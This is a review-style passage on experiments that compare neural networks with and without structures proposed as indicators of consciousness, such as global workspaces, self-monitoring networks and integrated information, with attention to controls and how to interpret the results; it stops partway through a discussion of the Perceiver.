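# Training networks with and without proposed indicators of consciousness

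## Indicators, network variants and controls

Neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed several theories that tie consciousness to a particular structure in the brain, such as a store of information that many brain systems share, or a system that tracks what other systems are doing. Simplified versions of these structures are fairly easy to build into an artificial neural network, a program made of many small, connected numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called the network's parameters, until the network produces the right outputs. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained networks with and without one of these structures, or removed it from a network after training, and compared the results. The networks in such a comparison are called variants. They differ in the chosen structure and are otherwise as similar as the experimenters can make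 them.

What a difference between variants means depends on the theory behind the structure, and on whatever else changed along with it.

### The indicator approach

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) surveyed the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness and worked out which computations each one treats as necessary. They turned these into a list of fourteen "indicator properties" that an AI system might have or lack. An indicator is weaker than a criterion, because Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of the properties is a better candidate for consciousness. A theorist may make the stronger claim that some property is necessary, or that four of them together suffice.

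How strongly indicators suggest that a system is conscious depends on how closely the system's computations resemble those in a theory, how good the evidence for that theory is, and how much credence one gives to computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Someone with 50% credence in a set of theoretical claims that together imply a system is conscious should have about 50% credence that it is conscious. Some indicators, found alone, barely change the probability that a system is conscious. Butlin and colleagues suggest that this may be true of recurrence and of merely having modules, although consciousness plausibly requires both.

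They distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour while it works quite differently, so the evidence has to come from inside the system. Long told Scientific American that one would check for a workspace by examining a system's architecture and the flow of information through it. Even that can be inconclusive, since a network that has learned to control a simulated body may or may not rely on a learned model of how its outputs change its inputs, and its wiring diagram and performance don't show which. Experiments that remove the structure are useful in such cases.

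In 2023, Butlin and colleagues judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that has the indicators. They restated the method in a journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which allows for indicators from future theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a later proposal that builds on the same tradition, reports that the 2025 article also argues that the method can accommodate theories outside computational functionalism.

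Biological naturalists, who think that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains, object to the whole procedure. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* argues that a computational indicator can never have better empirical support than the neural process that scientists measured in human brains. If this is right, finding a workspace in a network does not justify concluding that the network is probably conscious. Findings about whether the workspace helps the network do something would still stand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) proposes roughly this kind of research, using AI systems as experimental platforms to test how far the theories generalise beyond biology.

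### Four theories and what they ask for

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, starts from modules, subsystems that each specialise in one kind of task, such as recognising objects or controlling movement, and can run at the same time. The global workspace is a shared store of limited capacity. Modules compete to write to it, and the winning content goes back out to all of them, a step called broadcast. In this theory, a mental state is conscious when it is in the workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) illustrates the competition with binocular rivalry: when each eye sees a different picture, the viewer's experience flips between the two and never contains both. The paper contrasts the workspace with a pairwise architecture, in which modules send messages directly to one another and have no common store.

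A workspace requires broadcast as well as a bottleneck. If several input modules send their output through a small set of internal vectors (a latent bottleneck) to an output module, and nothing flows back, the network has limited capacity and may have selection, but it has no broadcast.

According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a first sweep of activity through the brain's visual areas picks out features without any experience of them. Signals then return from later areas to earlier ones, and this feedback produces the conscious perception of an organised scene. The counterpart in machine learning is a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into the same weights over several steps. Butlin and colleagues accept this algorithmic recurrence as an indicator and do not require physical loops in the hardware. Any finite run of a recurrent network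 can be reproduced by a network without loops that has more layers and repeated weights. Critics use this equivalence to argue against inferring consciousness from recurrence at all.

According to higher-order theories, consciousness depends on awareness of one's own mental states. Seeing a red apple involves a representation of the apple, and a higher-order representation is about that representation. Butlin and colleagues concentrate on a version called perceptual reality monitoring, in which a mechanism sorts perceptual activity into reliable signals and noise, and a perception becomes conscious when the mechanism marks it as reliable. Its defenders rely on an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006), in which people identified a briefly flashed shape equally well under two viewing conditions but said they had seen it more often in one condition than in the other. A good control in machine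 learning requires the same reasoning, which is to hold performance fixed and check whether something else still varies.

The last of the four, attention schema theory, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of where its attention is, much as it keeps a model of the body's posture, and that a person consciously sees an apple when this model represents attention to the apple. In a neural network, attention is a mechanism that gives some pieces of information more weight than others. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes a query for each word and compares it with a key for every word in the text. The better a key matches the query, the more of that key's word enters the new representation. Butlin and colleagues note that this mechanism contains no model of the attention itself. The theory requires such a model, which in a network is a special case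 of a self-model, a part that experimenters train to represent or predict the network's own internal states.

The table gives the eleven indicators from these theories and, for each, a direct way to build a network variant without it. The other three indicators on the list concern predictive coding, agency and embodiment.

| Indicator | In plain words | A variant without it |
|---|---|---|
| RPT-1 | Input modules process their own earlier state again | One pass through layers with separate weights |
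| RPT-2 | Perception represents whole scenes, with objects in relation to each other | A classifier that responds to local shape and texture |
| GWT-1 | Several specialised modules can work in parallel | One undivided network |
| GWT-2 | The workspace has limited capacity and a mechanism selects what enters | A store as large as everything the modules produce |
| GWT-3 | The workspace's content is available to all modules | Content that flows only forward to the output |
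| GWT-4 | The system's current state affects what enters next, so that it can consult modules in turn | Selection that depends on the new input alone |
| HOT-1 | Activity in perception can come from the world, from imagination or from noise | Perception with one noiseless source |
| HOT-2 | A monitor separates reliable perceptions from noise | The same perception with no monitor |
| HOT-3 | An agent acts on general beliefs and updates them according to the monitor | A monitor whose output affects nothing |
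| HOT-4 | Few units respond to each quality, and similar qualities get similar codes | Dense codes, or sharp categories |
| AST-1 | A model predicts the state of attention and helps to control it | Attention with no model of it |

### Access and phenomenal consciousness

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. A person smelling coffee has both, because they experience the smell and can use that information to mention it, look for the pot, or decide against another cup.

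Butlin and colleagues ask about phenomenal consciousness, but a comparison of network variants measures accuracy, speed of learning, success on unfamiliar tasks or the quality of confidence judgements. These all concern access consciousness. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) explicitly limit the connection they draw between consciousness and intelligence to access consciousness, and they see no ground for assuming phenomenal consciousness in artificial agents.

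Inferring experience from access requires a theory. Workspace theorists usually present theirs as an account of access. Butlin and colleagues read it as an account of experience too, because the two may coincide even though they are different concepts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also read it this way. They treat it as uncontroversial that a machine that met their workspace conditions would be access conscious, and focus their argument on phenomenal consciousness. Some researchers, including some proponents of workspace theory and attention schema theory, oppose the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose to reframe it as a way of reconciling sensory and cognitive theories. For anyone who keeps the distinction, a workspace could improve a network on every available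 measure and still leave open whether the network has experiences.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, experimenters train two networks on the same data, one with the proposed structure and one without it, and test both on new examples. They can also modify an existing network and compare it with the original. Butlin and colleagues describe how Pang and colleagues (2021) added feedback connections to an image network whose signals had run in only one direction. The modified network showed signs of sensitivity to the Kanizsa illusion, in which people see the edges of a shape that hasn't been drawn, while the original did not. This result may not bear on consciousness, since Lamme holds that the illusion requires perceptual inference but not the organisation of a scene. Feedback also adds computation, so experimenters have to rule out the extra computation as the cause of the difference.

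To lesion a single trained network, the experimenter silences one component, often by setting its output to zero, leaves every other parameter unchanged and tests the network again. A fall in performance shows that the network relied on the component, but can exaggerate how much. The rest of the network has probably never received a string of zeros from that component, so it may fail because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. Replacing the component's output with its average reduces this problem. Lesioning another component of the same size also helps, because it provides a second fall in performance for comparison.

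If the structure has an adjustable size, experimenters can vary it, for instance by training a series of networks whose workspaces hold 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers. This suits workspace theory well because the theory requires the workspace to hold less than the modules together produce. Once the workspace is large enough to hold all of their output, the network no longer has the indicator, even though it still has the component. Butlin and colleagues report the argument that a bottleneck forces a network to learn compact, useful representations. If so, performance should peak at an intermediate size. If performance keeps rising with size instead, the workspace is more likely just adding general capacity to the network.

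In a transplant, the component keeps working and only its content changes. The experimenter runs the network on one input, such as a picture of a red square, records the message in the workspace, and inserts that message into a run on a picture of a blue circle. If the network answers "red square", the workspace's content controls the answer. If it still answers "blue circle", the information is reaching the output by another route, since a trained network can contain a workspace without using it. The same network produced the inserted message, so it is closer to the network's usual messages than a string of zeros would be. A transplant cannot show whether a network with no workspace would have done worse.

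### Training without a part and removing it afterwards

Lesioning a trained network takes less compute than training a second network without the component, but the two methods can give opposite results. Training adjusts all the parameters together, so a network that lacks a workspace from the start can learn to compensate. Its modules may come to duplicate each other's work, or information may travel through connections designed for another purpose. A lesioned network has had no chance to compensate, and its remaining modules may depend on the workspace they were trained with.

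Training a network without a part therefore tests whether anything else could have done that part's job, while a lesion tests whether a particular trained network relies on the part to do it. A network's performance may collapse when its workspace is removed, even though a network trained without one performs as well as the intact original. The opposite can happen if a structure steers the network towards good representations early in training but is not needed afterwards. Removing the structure then does little harm, but the variant trained without it performs worse. Retraining the lesioned network for a while provides an intermediate test, and the speed of recovery gives some indication of how much the remaining network had to change to replace the missing part.

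### A worked example

Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a network of several modules answers 70% of test questions correctly. The experimenters add a workspace, train the new network from scratch, and get 80%. The workspace adds 300,000 parameters to the modules' one million and requires more computation on every question, so they also build a matched control. It has the same modules and another 300,000 parameters in an ordinary layer that does a similar amount of computation but has no limited store, no competition and no broadcast. The control gets 79%, so nine of the ten points came from the extra parameters and computation, and only one can be credited to the workspace.

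Now suppose that silencing the workspace in the trained network lowers its performance by thirty points, to 50%. This could happen even if training with a workspace gives only a one-point advantage over training without one. The network learned to send most of its information through the workspace, but it could have learned to do nearly as well without one.

Even the one point may be luck. Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the examples in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes those choices, and the same architecture trained from two seeds will typically end up with two slightly different scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each variant has five seeds, then the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

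$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{5} + \frac{1.5^2}{5}} \approx 0.95$$

points. Two variants with no real difference would show a gap of one point or more, in one direction or the other, about three times in ten. The gap of ten points over the baseline is safe. With eighteen seeds for each variant the standard error falls to half a point, and the workspace's one point starts to be worth arguing about. Training a small network eighteen times is cheap; for a large language model even a second run may be out of reach.

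### What has to stay equal

Parameters and computation are the easiest things to count, but a control made of ordinary layers of the same size can't match a recurrent block on both. A recurrent block that runs one layer four times has the parameters of one layer and does the computation of four. A control with one ordinary layer has the same number of parameters but a quarter of the computation, while a control with four separate layers has the same computation but four times the parameters. A careful study of recurrence therefore needs both controls.

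Unequal tuning is harder to spot in a finished paper. Settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) can change a score by more than the effect being studied. A team that tries forty settings for its new architecture but copies the baseline's settings from elsewhere is comparing the best of forty attempts with a single attempt. Experimenters should try the same number of settings for each variant and choose among those settings using data separate from the final test data.

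Variants can also differ in the information available to them, which is probably the easiest difference to overlook. A workspace lets a vision module use a hearing module's output. A control with larger, unconnected modules has the right size but lacks that information, so its deficit might reflect the absence of any communication between modules rather than of a workspace in particular. A pairwise control is better because every module can communicate with every other and only the common store is missing. The ordinary layer in the worked example has to mix the modules' outputs for the same reason. Self-models raise a related difficulty because learning to predict the network's own states adds a training target. A fair control also has an added target, one that is comparably difficult but concerns something other than the network itself.

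Some indicators also entail others. According to Butlin and colleagues, broadcast entails recurrence, because content that returns to the input modules has to influence their further processing. Removing broadcast can therefore remove recurrence too, and the loss of either could explain a drop in performance. To isolate the effect of broadcast, an experimenter has to let each module keep receiving its own earlier state and cut only the input from other modules.

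## Early simulations of workspaces, second-order networks and evolved agents, 1998 to 2014

Most of the people who first implemented these theories as networks wanted to show that the proposed mechanism works at all and behaves roughly as people do. Comparing variants was a secondary aim, so the quality of the controls varies.

### A workspace for the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as "green" printed in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Ignoring the word takes effort because reading is so well practised. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, built a small network that learns this task using a global workspace. Dehaene (2026) still cites the paper in his lectures as a source of the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, the version of Baars's theory that he developed with Changeux.

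The network has four input units for colour words, four for ink colours and four output units for the colour names. Dehaene and colleagues wired each word and each colour directly to its name by hand, and made the word connections stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. They also designed the signals described below by hand. The workspace units started with random, patchy connections to and from these processors, and their role had to be learned.

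Signals coming down from the workspace multiply a unit's other input. The activity of an excitatory unit is

$$S = \text{sigmoid}\big(S_{\text{asc}} \, F(S_{\text{desc}})\big)$$

where $S_{\text{desc}}$ is the input from the workspace and $S_{\text{asc}}$ is everything else. $F$ equals 1 when the workspace is silent, and ranges from 0 to 2. The workspace can therefore double a unit's ordinary input at most, or cancel it.

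A vigilance signal controls how active the workspace is. Each correct answer lowers vigilance by a tenth of its value, and each error raises it halfway to its maximum of 1, for example from 0.2 to 0.6. An error also temporarily weakens the connections between the workspace units that were active, which breaks up the current pattern and lets another form.

In a run of 200 trials, the Stroop task began without warning after trial 20. The network had not needed its workspace until then, because the direct connections are enough to name a colour shown alone or to read a word despite a conflicting colour. It then made a string of errors on the new task. Vigilance rose, and workspace patterns replaced one another for about 30 trials until one stabilised. This pattern amplified the colour units, suppressed the word units and sustained its own activity between trials. Such a pattern appeared in every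 simulation, after roughly 5 to 50 trials.

Dehaene and colleagues' evidence that the network needs its workspace comes from moments when workspace activity lapsed by itself. They report no run with the workspace removed. While the task was still effortful, every lapse led to an error, and the error reactivated the workspace. Later the direct connections had changed enough for the workspace to become inactive without causing errors. But if the network has to answer after the stimulus has gone, even plain colour naming requires workspace activity, because the loop between workspace and processors maintains the information.

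These lapses are informative in one respect that an artificial lesion is not, since a quiet workspace is a state the network often enters anyway. They leave open whether a network trained without a workspace would have failed, and the learning rule gives some reason to doubt it. After each answer, the connection between two excitatory units changes by

$$\Delta w = \varepsilon \, R \, S_{\text{pre}} \, (2S_{\text{post}} - 1)$$

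where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step, $R$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and the two $S$ terms are the activities of the sending and receiving units. Take a network with no workspace that wrongly reads the word. The word unit and its name are both active, so their connection changes by about −ε. The colour unit is active and its name is not, so that connection changes by about +ε. Every error pushes both connections the right way, and such a network would probably learn the task by getting it wrong often enough. The workspace's contribution would then be to produce correct answers many trials earlier. Training that variant would have settled the matter.

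Dehaene and colleagues offer a model of mental effort and say they do not aim to describe a conscious workspace exhaustively. They count it as progress that the network learns the Stroop task without a unit wired in advance to represent the rule, which earlier models had. They also predict that two frontal brain regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, should be active under the same conditions as the workspace units. *Apophatic science* (2021), a critical paper on computational models of consciousness, attributes to Dehaene the view that the model is conscious because it implements his theory. But the sentence it quotes from him makes a weaker claim, defining which representations the theory calls conscious.

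### Networks that bet on their own answers

Dehaene and colleagues listed self-representation among the things their model lacked. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) built their model around it in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*. They argue that a network that recognises digits has knowledge about digits, but can use it only to recognise them and has no access to it as knowledge. They therefore added a second network, which takes as input the activity of the first network's hidden units, the units between input and output.

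In their first simulation, Cleeremans and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the states of all 35 units in the first network from the states of that network's five hidden units. After 50 to 100 passes through the ten digits, the second network's error had fallen further from its starting level than the first network's had. They conclude that the first network's internal codes become useful to an observer before they support good performance. This conclusion is weak because the two networks had different tasks and five of the second network's 35 targets were also its inputs.

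The second simulation added betting. A first network with 100 hidden units learned to name digits from 7 inputs, one for each segment of a digital-watch display. A second network read those hidden units and learned to activate a "high wager" output when the first was right and a "low wager" output when it was wrong. Cleeremans and colleagues trained the second network at two learning rates, 0.1 for "high awareness" and one ten-millionth for "low awareness". The slow variant is a reasonable matched control, since it has all the same parts but hardly learns to use them. The bets are less impressive, because a monitor that tracked only the first network's recent success rate would produce much the same pattern. They were mostly low early on, when the first network was usually wrong, and mostly high later, when it was usually right. Around the 40th pass, when it named half the digits correctly,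 betting was at chance.

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, modelled three experiments in which people had bet on their own decisions. One concerned GY, a patient with blindsight, who can locate some stimuli without being aware of seeing them. In the simulation, the first network learned to reproduce its input pattern at its output. Each unit in a second layer, the comparator, computed the difference between one input unit and the matching output unit, and two wager units used these differences to place a bet. The researchers set the comparator's incoming connections by hand, but trained the first network and the connections from the comparator to the wager units.

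To imitate blindsight, the researchers tested 15 trained networks on familiar patterns and on noisier versions of them. They decided against cutting the link between the two networks because that would obviously separate performance from betting. The same objection applies to lesions generally. If a part is the only route to a report, removing it will stop the report, so that result shows nothing new. Experimenters repeated the blindsight design with an artificial agent in 2025.

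The table compares GY with the networks. A bet is advantageous if it is high after a correct answer or low after a wrong one. The last column gives the type-2 AUROC, calculated here from the published percentages. This is the probability that confidence is higher on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5.

| | Correct answers | Advantageous bets | Type-2 AUROC |
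|---|---|---|---|
| GY, weak stimuli | 74% | 32% | 0.47 |
| GY, strong stimuli | 90% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 48.5% | 0.64 |
| Networks, clear patterns | 80% | 66% | 0.70 |

Noise barely changed the networks' accuracy, so the comparison holds performance nearly constant, unlike the experiment with GY. By Pasquali and colleagues' own figures, 29 of every 31 high bets on noisy patterns followed a correct answer, although they describe the bets on noisy patterns as being at chance level. Noise mainly made high bets rarer, and the bets still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. GY's bets on weak stimuli did not separate them at all, so the simulation reproduces his reluctance to bet high much better than his lack of insight into his own accuracy.

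The second experiment used letter strings from an artificial grammar. The researchers first trained the second network to bet using random patterns, then froze it and reset the first network. The frozen network could still bet on the new material, so what it had learned was not tied to particular patterns. After short training on the grammar, the networks classified 72% of strings correctly and 56% of their bets were advantageous. After long training, the figures were 98% and 65%. Because accuracy rose along with the share of advantageous bets, the difference in betting is hard to interpret.

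The last simulation has no comparator. The first network learns to choose among four decks of cards with different payoffs, and the second learns to bet from the first network's hidden units. Changing only the second network's learning rate did not affect the card choices. Good betting lagged behind good choices at a low rate and followed them closely at a high rate.

It is the cleanest manipulation in the paper, but Pasquali and colleagues think this second network lacks something important, because it depends on the first network's task and does not represent accuracy as such. This is in tension with their "radical plasticity thesis", which holds that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations. They consider the fully learned self-monitoring inadequate, and the kind they consider better relies on fixed wiring. They expect that the learned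 kind could develop into the better kind over many tasks, but they did not simulate this.

They also say that none of their networks is conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues had added a further requirement in 2007, that the system care about what happens to it. The bets do not influence the answers in any of these simulations, so a second network could not have improved performance on the main task.

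### Integrated information in evolved agents

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a quantity that depends on a system's causal organisation. The quantity is roughly the information in the whole system beyond what its parts contain separately. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, measured it in simulated agents whose wiring evolved. For a network $X$ divided into parts $P_k$, they calculate

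$$\varphi = \sum_k H\big(P_k(t-1) \mid P_k(t)\big) - H\big(X(t-1) \mid X(t)\big)$$

where $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains once $B$ is known. They use the division that separates the network at its weakest informational link, after adjusting for the size of the parts, and then look for the group of units with the highest value.

Suppose two binary units copy each other's state at every step, and all states are equally likely. The present state of the pair determines its previous state exactly, but the present state of either unit alone gives no information about that unit's own past. The pair therefore gives 2 bits of information about its past, the units taken separately give 0, and φ is the difference, 2 bits. If each unit copies its own state instead, the units taken separately also give 2 bits, so φ is 0.

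The agents have six sensors, two motor units and four internal units, each either on or off. They cross a maze of walls with one door in each. A signal in the doorway indicates whether the next door lies to the right. The signal vanishes when the agent leaves, so the agent has to remember it to use it. Edlund and colleagues fixed the body, the maze and the scoring. Mutation and selection determined the connections and the logic of each gate, in 64 separate runs with 300 agents over 50,000 generations.

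Across the 64 runs, the rank correlation between final fitness and integrated information was 0.937. For a measure that needs less computation because it always splits the network into single units, the correlation was 0.784, and for four other measures it ranged from 0.335 to 0.776. Some of this correlation may come from agents acquiring a single ability, because the runs fell largely into two groups according to whether their agents used the door signal. One bit of memory is enough to use that signal. The fittest agent, at 88% of the maximum score, had one working memory unit and a central circuit that ran mostly forwards. Another agent relied on feedback between memory and motors and reached 74%.

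In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues varied the environment. Their agents have two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units, and move sideways to catch or avoid falling blocks depending on the blocks' size. For each of four tasks, 50 independent lineages evolved for 60,000 generations from agents with no connections. The paper uses a later version of the theory, in which a network without feedback between units scores zero, even if individual units feed back to themselves. The 2011 formula can give a one-way connection a positive score, so the two sets of values are not comparable.

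| Task | Catch | Avoid | Mean final score | Best score with zero integration | Mean correlation of integration with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 94% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | 94% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | Sizes 1, 4 | Sizes 2, 3 | 83% | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 4 | Sizes 3, 6 | Sizes 4, 5 | 80% | 89.8% | 0.50 |

In Task 1, only the block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once, so the agent can distinguish it from the block of size 1 with a single reading and needs memory only for the direction of movement. Task 4 requires the agent to combine sensor readings from at least three time steps. Integration rose with these demands. It also rose when Albantakis and colleagues disabled one sensor in Task 1 without changing the task, which forced the agents to rely more on memory.

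The agents with perfect scores allow a rough, unplanned comparison of networks with and without integration. Thirteen lineages solved Task 1 perfectly, and seven of those had no integration. In one lineage, fitness jumped when the network lost its integration. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect lineages were integrated, and in Task 4 all eight lineages that scored above 90% were integrated. Feedback seems to be optional for easy tasks and to become more useful as tasks get harder.

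These results depend heavily on the limit of four hidden units. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) attribute the advantage of integrated networks to their ability to fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. A network without feedback could do the same work if it had more units, so the experiments show what evolution favours when units are scarce. The pressure towards integration also depends on how fitness is determined. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), agents evolved significantly less integration when their fitness did not depend on interacting with other agents.

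Albantakis and colleagues argue that, if the theory is right, the rise in integration could plausibly explain why consciousness evolved. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) uses the same simulations to argue that consciousness is adaptive, but grants that the theory leaves open what function, if any, experience itself has.

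## Shared workspaces and latent bottlenecks in deep networks, 2019 to 2022

Two decades after the Stroop model, machine-learning researchers could train networks of several modules end to end on images, video and games. They had to decide how the modules should exchange information, a question that workspace theory also answers.

Modular networks usually passed information directly between pairs of modules. Recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), which Anirudh Goyal, Alex Lamb and others introduced in 2019, split the state of a recurrent network into several modules. At every step the modules compete for the new input, and only the few that match it best update their states. The modules then communicate by attention, each comparing its query with the keys of all the others. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced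 this exchange with a shared store and compared the two arrangements, both in RIMs and in several kinds of transformer.

### Writing, updating and broadcasting

The store $M$ consists of a few vectors called slots. The states of all the modules form the rows of a matrix $R$. Each slot computes a query from its current content, each module computes a key and a value, and the candidate for the new content is

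$$\hat{M} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(M W^q)(R W^e)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R W^v$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned and $d$ is the length of a key. The product of queries and keys gives a score for every pair of slot and module. The softmax turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so one module can gain weight only if others lose it. This is the competition.

If three modules score 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, soft competition lets all three write to it, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Hard competition lets only the $k$ highest scorers write. With $k = 2$, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third module contributes nothing.

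The slots do not simply take on the new content. Two gates, $I$ and $F$, hold numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the modules' inputs and the old store, and the update is

$$M^{t} = I \odot \tanh(\hat{M}) + F \odot M^{t-1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $I$ is near 0 and $F$ near 1, a slot keeps what it had.

In the broadcast step, every module reads from the slots, including modules that did not get to write. Module $k$ compares its own query with a key from each slot $j$, which gives weights $s_{k,j}$ that again add up to 1, and adds the slots' values $v_j$ to its state in those proportions:

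$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{k,j} \, v_j$$

Each module then applies its ordinary update, and the cycle repeats at the next time step in a recurrent network or the next layer in a transformer.

This design has broadcast (GWT-3). The current state of the workspace also affects what enters next, as GWT-4 requires, because each slot's query depends on what the slot contains. It is less certain that the design has specialised modules (GWT-1), because in the plain transformer versions a "module" is a position in the input, such as one patch of an image, and every position uses the same weights.

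### The cost of communication

Connecting 100 modules pairwise takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed links. If the modules communicate through a workspace of 8 slots instead, they need 800 links for writing and 800 for reading, or 1,600 in all. Doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairwise links but only doubles the number of workspace links.

With $n$ modules and $m$ slots, a workspace needs fewer links than pairwise communication only if $n$ is greater than $2m + 1$. Goyal and colleagues' standard settings for RIMs are six modules and four slots, which require 48 links with a workspace and 30 without one. In those networks, any advantage of the workspace must come from something other than having fewer links.

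### Results on seven tasks

Four of the tasks use images or video. In the simplest, a transformer has to determine whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. In Sort-of-CLEVR, it is given a picture of six coloured shapes and answers questions about one object ("What is the shape of the red object?") or a relation between objects. In CATER, it is given a video in which objects move around a 6 × 6 grid and sometimes cover one another, and has to identify the cell where a target object ends up. In MultiMNIST, a network generates images of four handwritten digits, pixel by pixel.

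The other three tasks are predicting how bouncing balls will move, playing Atari games, and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). For these tasks and MultiMNIST, Goyal and colleagues started from existing modular networks: RIMs; TIMs, which are transformers whose layers are divided into competing mechanisms; and SCOFF, a recurrent model that assigns objects to separate modules.

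| Task and measure | Network without a workspace | Same network with a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles, accuracy | Transformer: lower | Higher, and faster to learn |
| Sort-of-CLEVR, accuracy | Transformer: lower | Higher, and faster to learn |
| CATER, correct cell | Transformer: 70.83% | Soft 71.33%, hard 71.07% |
| MultiMNIST, test loss | TIMs: 0.000050 | 0.000042 |
| Bouncing balls, separation of objects (1 is perfect) | SCOFF: 0.276 | 0.915 with five slots |
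| Atari, median score relative to RIMs | RIMs: 1 | 1.13 on the first game, 1.11 on the second |
| WikiText-103, prediction error | TIMs: highest | Soft lower, hard lowest |

The Atari networks trained on one of three games for 10 million steps and then on one of twelve others for another 10 million, giving 36 pairs of games. An improvement on the second game could therefore reflect better transfer from the first.

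The workspace version did better every time, but some margins were small. On CATER, the soft version led the ordinary transformer by half a point, with reported uncertainties of 0.34 and 0.44 points. When networks could name five cells instead of one, the soft version scored 88.3%, compared with 88.33% for a transformer with separate weights in every layer and no workspace.

Soft competition did slightly better than hard competition at naming the correct cell in CATER, but hard competition did better on WikiText-103, where two of the four mechanisms could write at a time.

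Goyal and colleagues report matching network sizes on only two of the seven tasks. Parameter counts are within 10% of each other on WikiText-103, but are only loosely matched on MultiMNIST, where they range from 1 million to 1.8 million. CATER provides indirect evidence against an effect of size, because the transformer with separate weights in every layer has more parameters than the ordinary one but named the correct cell slightly less often, at 70.17%.

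### What the ablations isolate

The most informative comparisons change only part of the workspace. On Sort-of-CLEVR, Goyal and colleagues trained a transformer that applies pairwise attention twice in every layer. The second round lets a message combine information from more than two positions, as a workspace does, but the network has no common store. This variant is the paper's closest approximation to a matched control, and it performed clearly worse than the workspace. A network with both a workspace and pairwise attention also performed worse than one with only the workspace. That counts against the idea that the workspace helps merely by adding routes for information.

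In another variant the slots were reset at every layer, and the network learned much more slowly. The Set Transformer, one of the baselines, also sends information through a small set of vectors and back to every position, but the queries that fill those vectors are fixed after training, and the vectors' content is not carried to the next layer. It scored 65.3% on CATER, well below the ordinary transformer, so a bottleneck with a return path was not an advantage in itself. Much of the benefit may come from a store that persists and adapts to the input, although the Set Transformer also differs from the workspace in other details.

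The experiments include no variant in which every module writes with equal weight, which would remove competition, and none in which the slots feed only the output, which would remove broadcast. The results therefore support the design as a whole, but the contribution of each indicator remains unknown.

Goyal and colleagues also varied the size of the workspace on the bouncing balls. With 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 slots, the scores for separating the objects were 0.154, 0.487, 0.915, 0.891 and 0.351. Performance peaks at an intermediate size, as it should if the bottleneck is useful, and Goyal and colleagues interpret it that way. But the drop from eight slots to ten is suspiciously steep. It is hard to see why enlarging the workspace by a quarter would by itself cut the score by more than half, and unstable training could produce the same drop. The comparison with SCOFF also compares the best of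 five workspace sizes with a baseline that has no such setting. With two or ten slots, the lead over SCOFF shrinks or disappears, and two slots did worse than no workspace.

### The Perceiver's latent bottleneck

Around the same time, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues built a similar store for a practical purpose. Their 2021 paper, *Perceiver*, describes a transformer that can take in hundreds of thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a sound recording, without assumptions tailored to one kind of data. Comparing 100,000 inputs with one another would take 10 billion comparisons, so the Perceiver uses a small set of latent vectors to query the inputs, a step called cross-attention. With 500 latent vectors (a number chosen here for illustration), one round of querying takes 50 million comparisons. The latent vectors then exchange information with one another by self-attention,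 which takes little computation because there are so few of them, and query the inputs again.

Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argued that the Perceiver meets the requirements of global workspace theory even though nobody designed it to. They derived four criteria from the theory: the workspace must handle a changing set of modules, attend to them selectively, maintain information over time, and manipulate it. Their version of the Perceiver passes the workspace's content to output modules through a second round of cross-attention, and repeats the whole cycle at each time step.

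They compared it with three variants that replaced cross-attention, self-attention, or both. They replaced cross-attention with an ordinary layer that takes all the modules and the old workspace as one long input, and self-attention with a step that copies the workspace unchanged. All four networks had a workspace of 512 units and nearly the same number of parameters.

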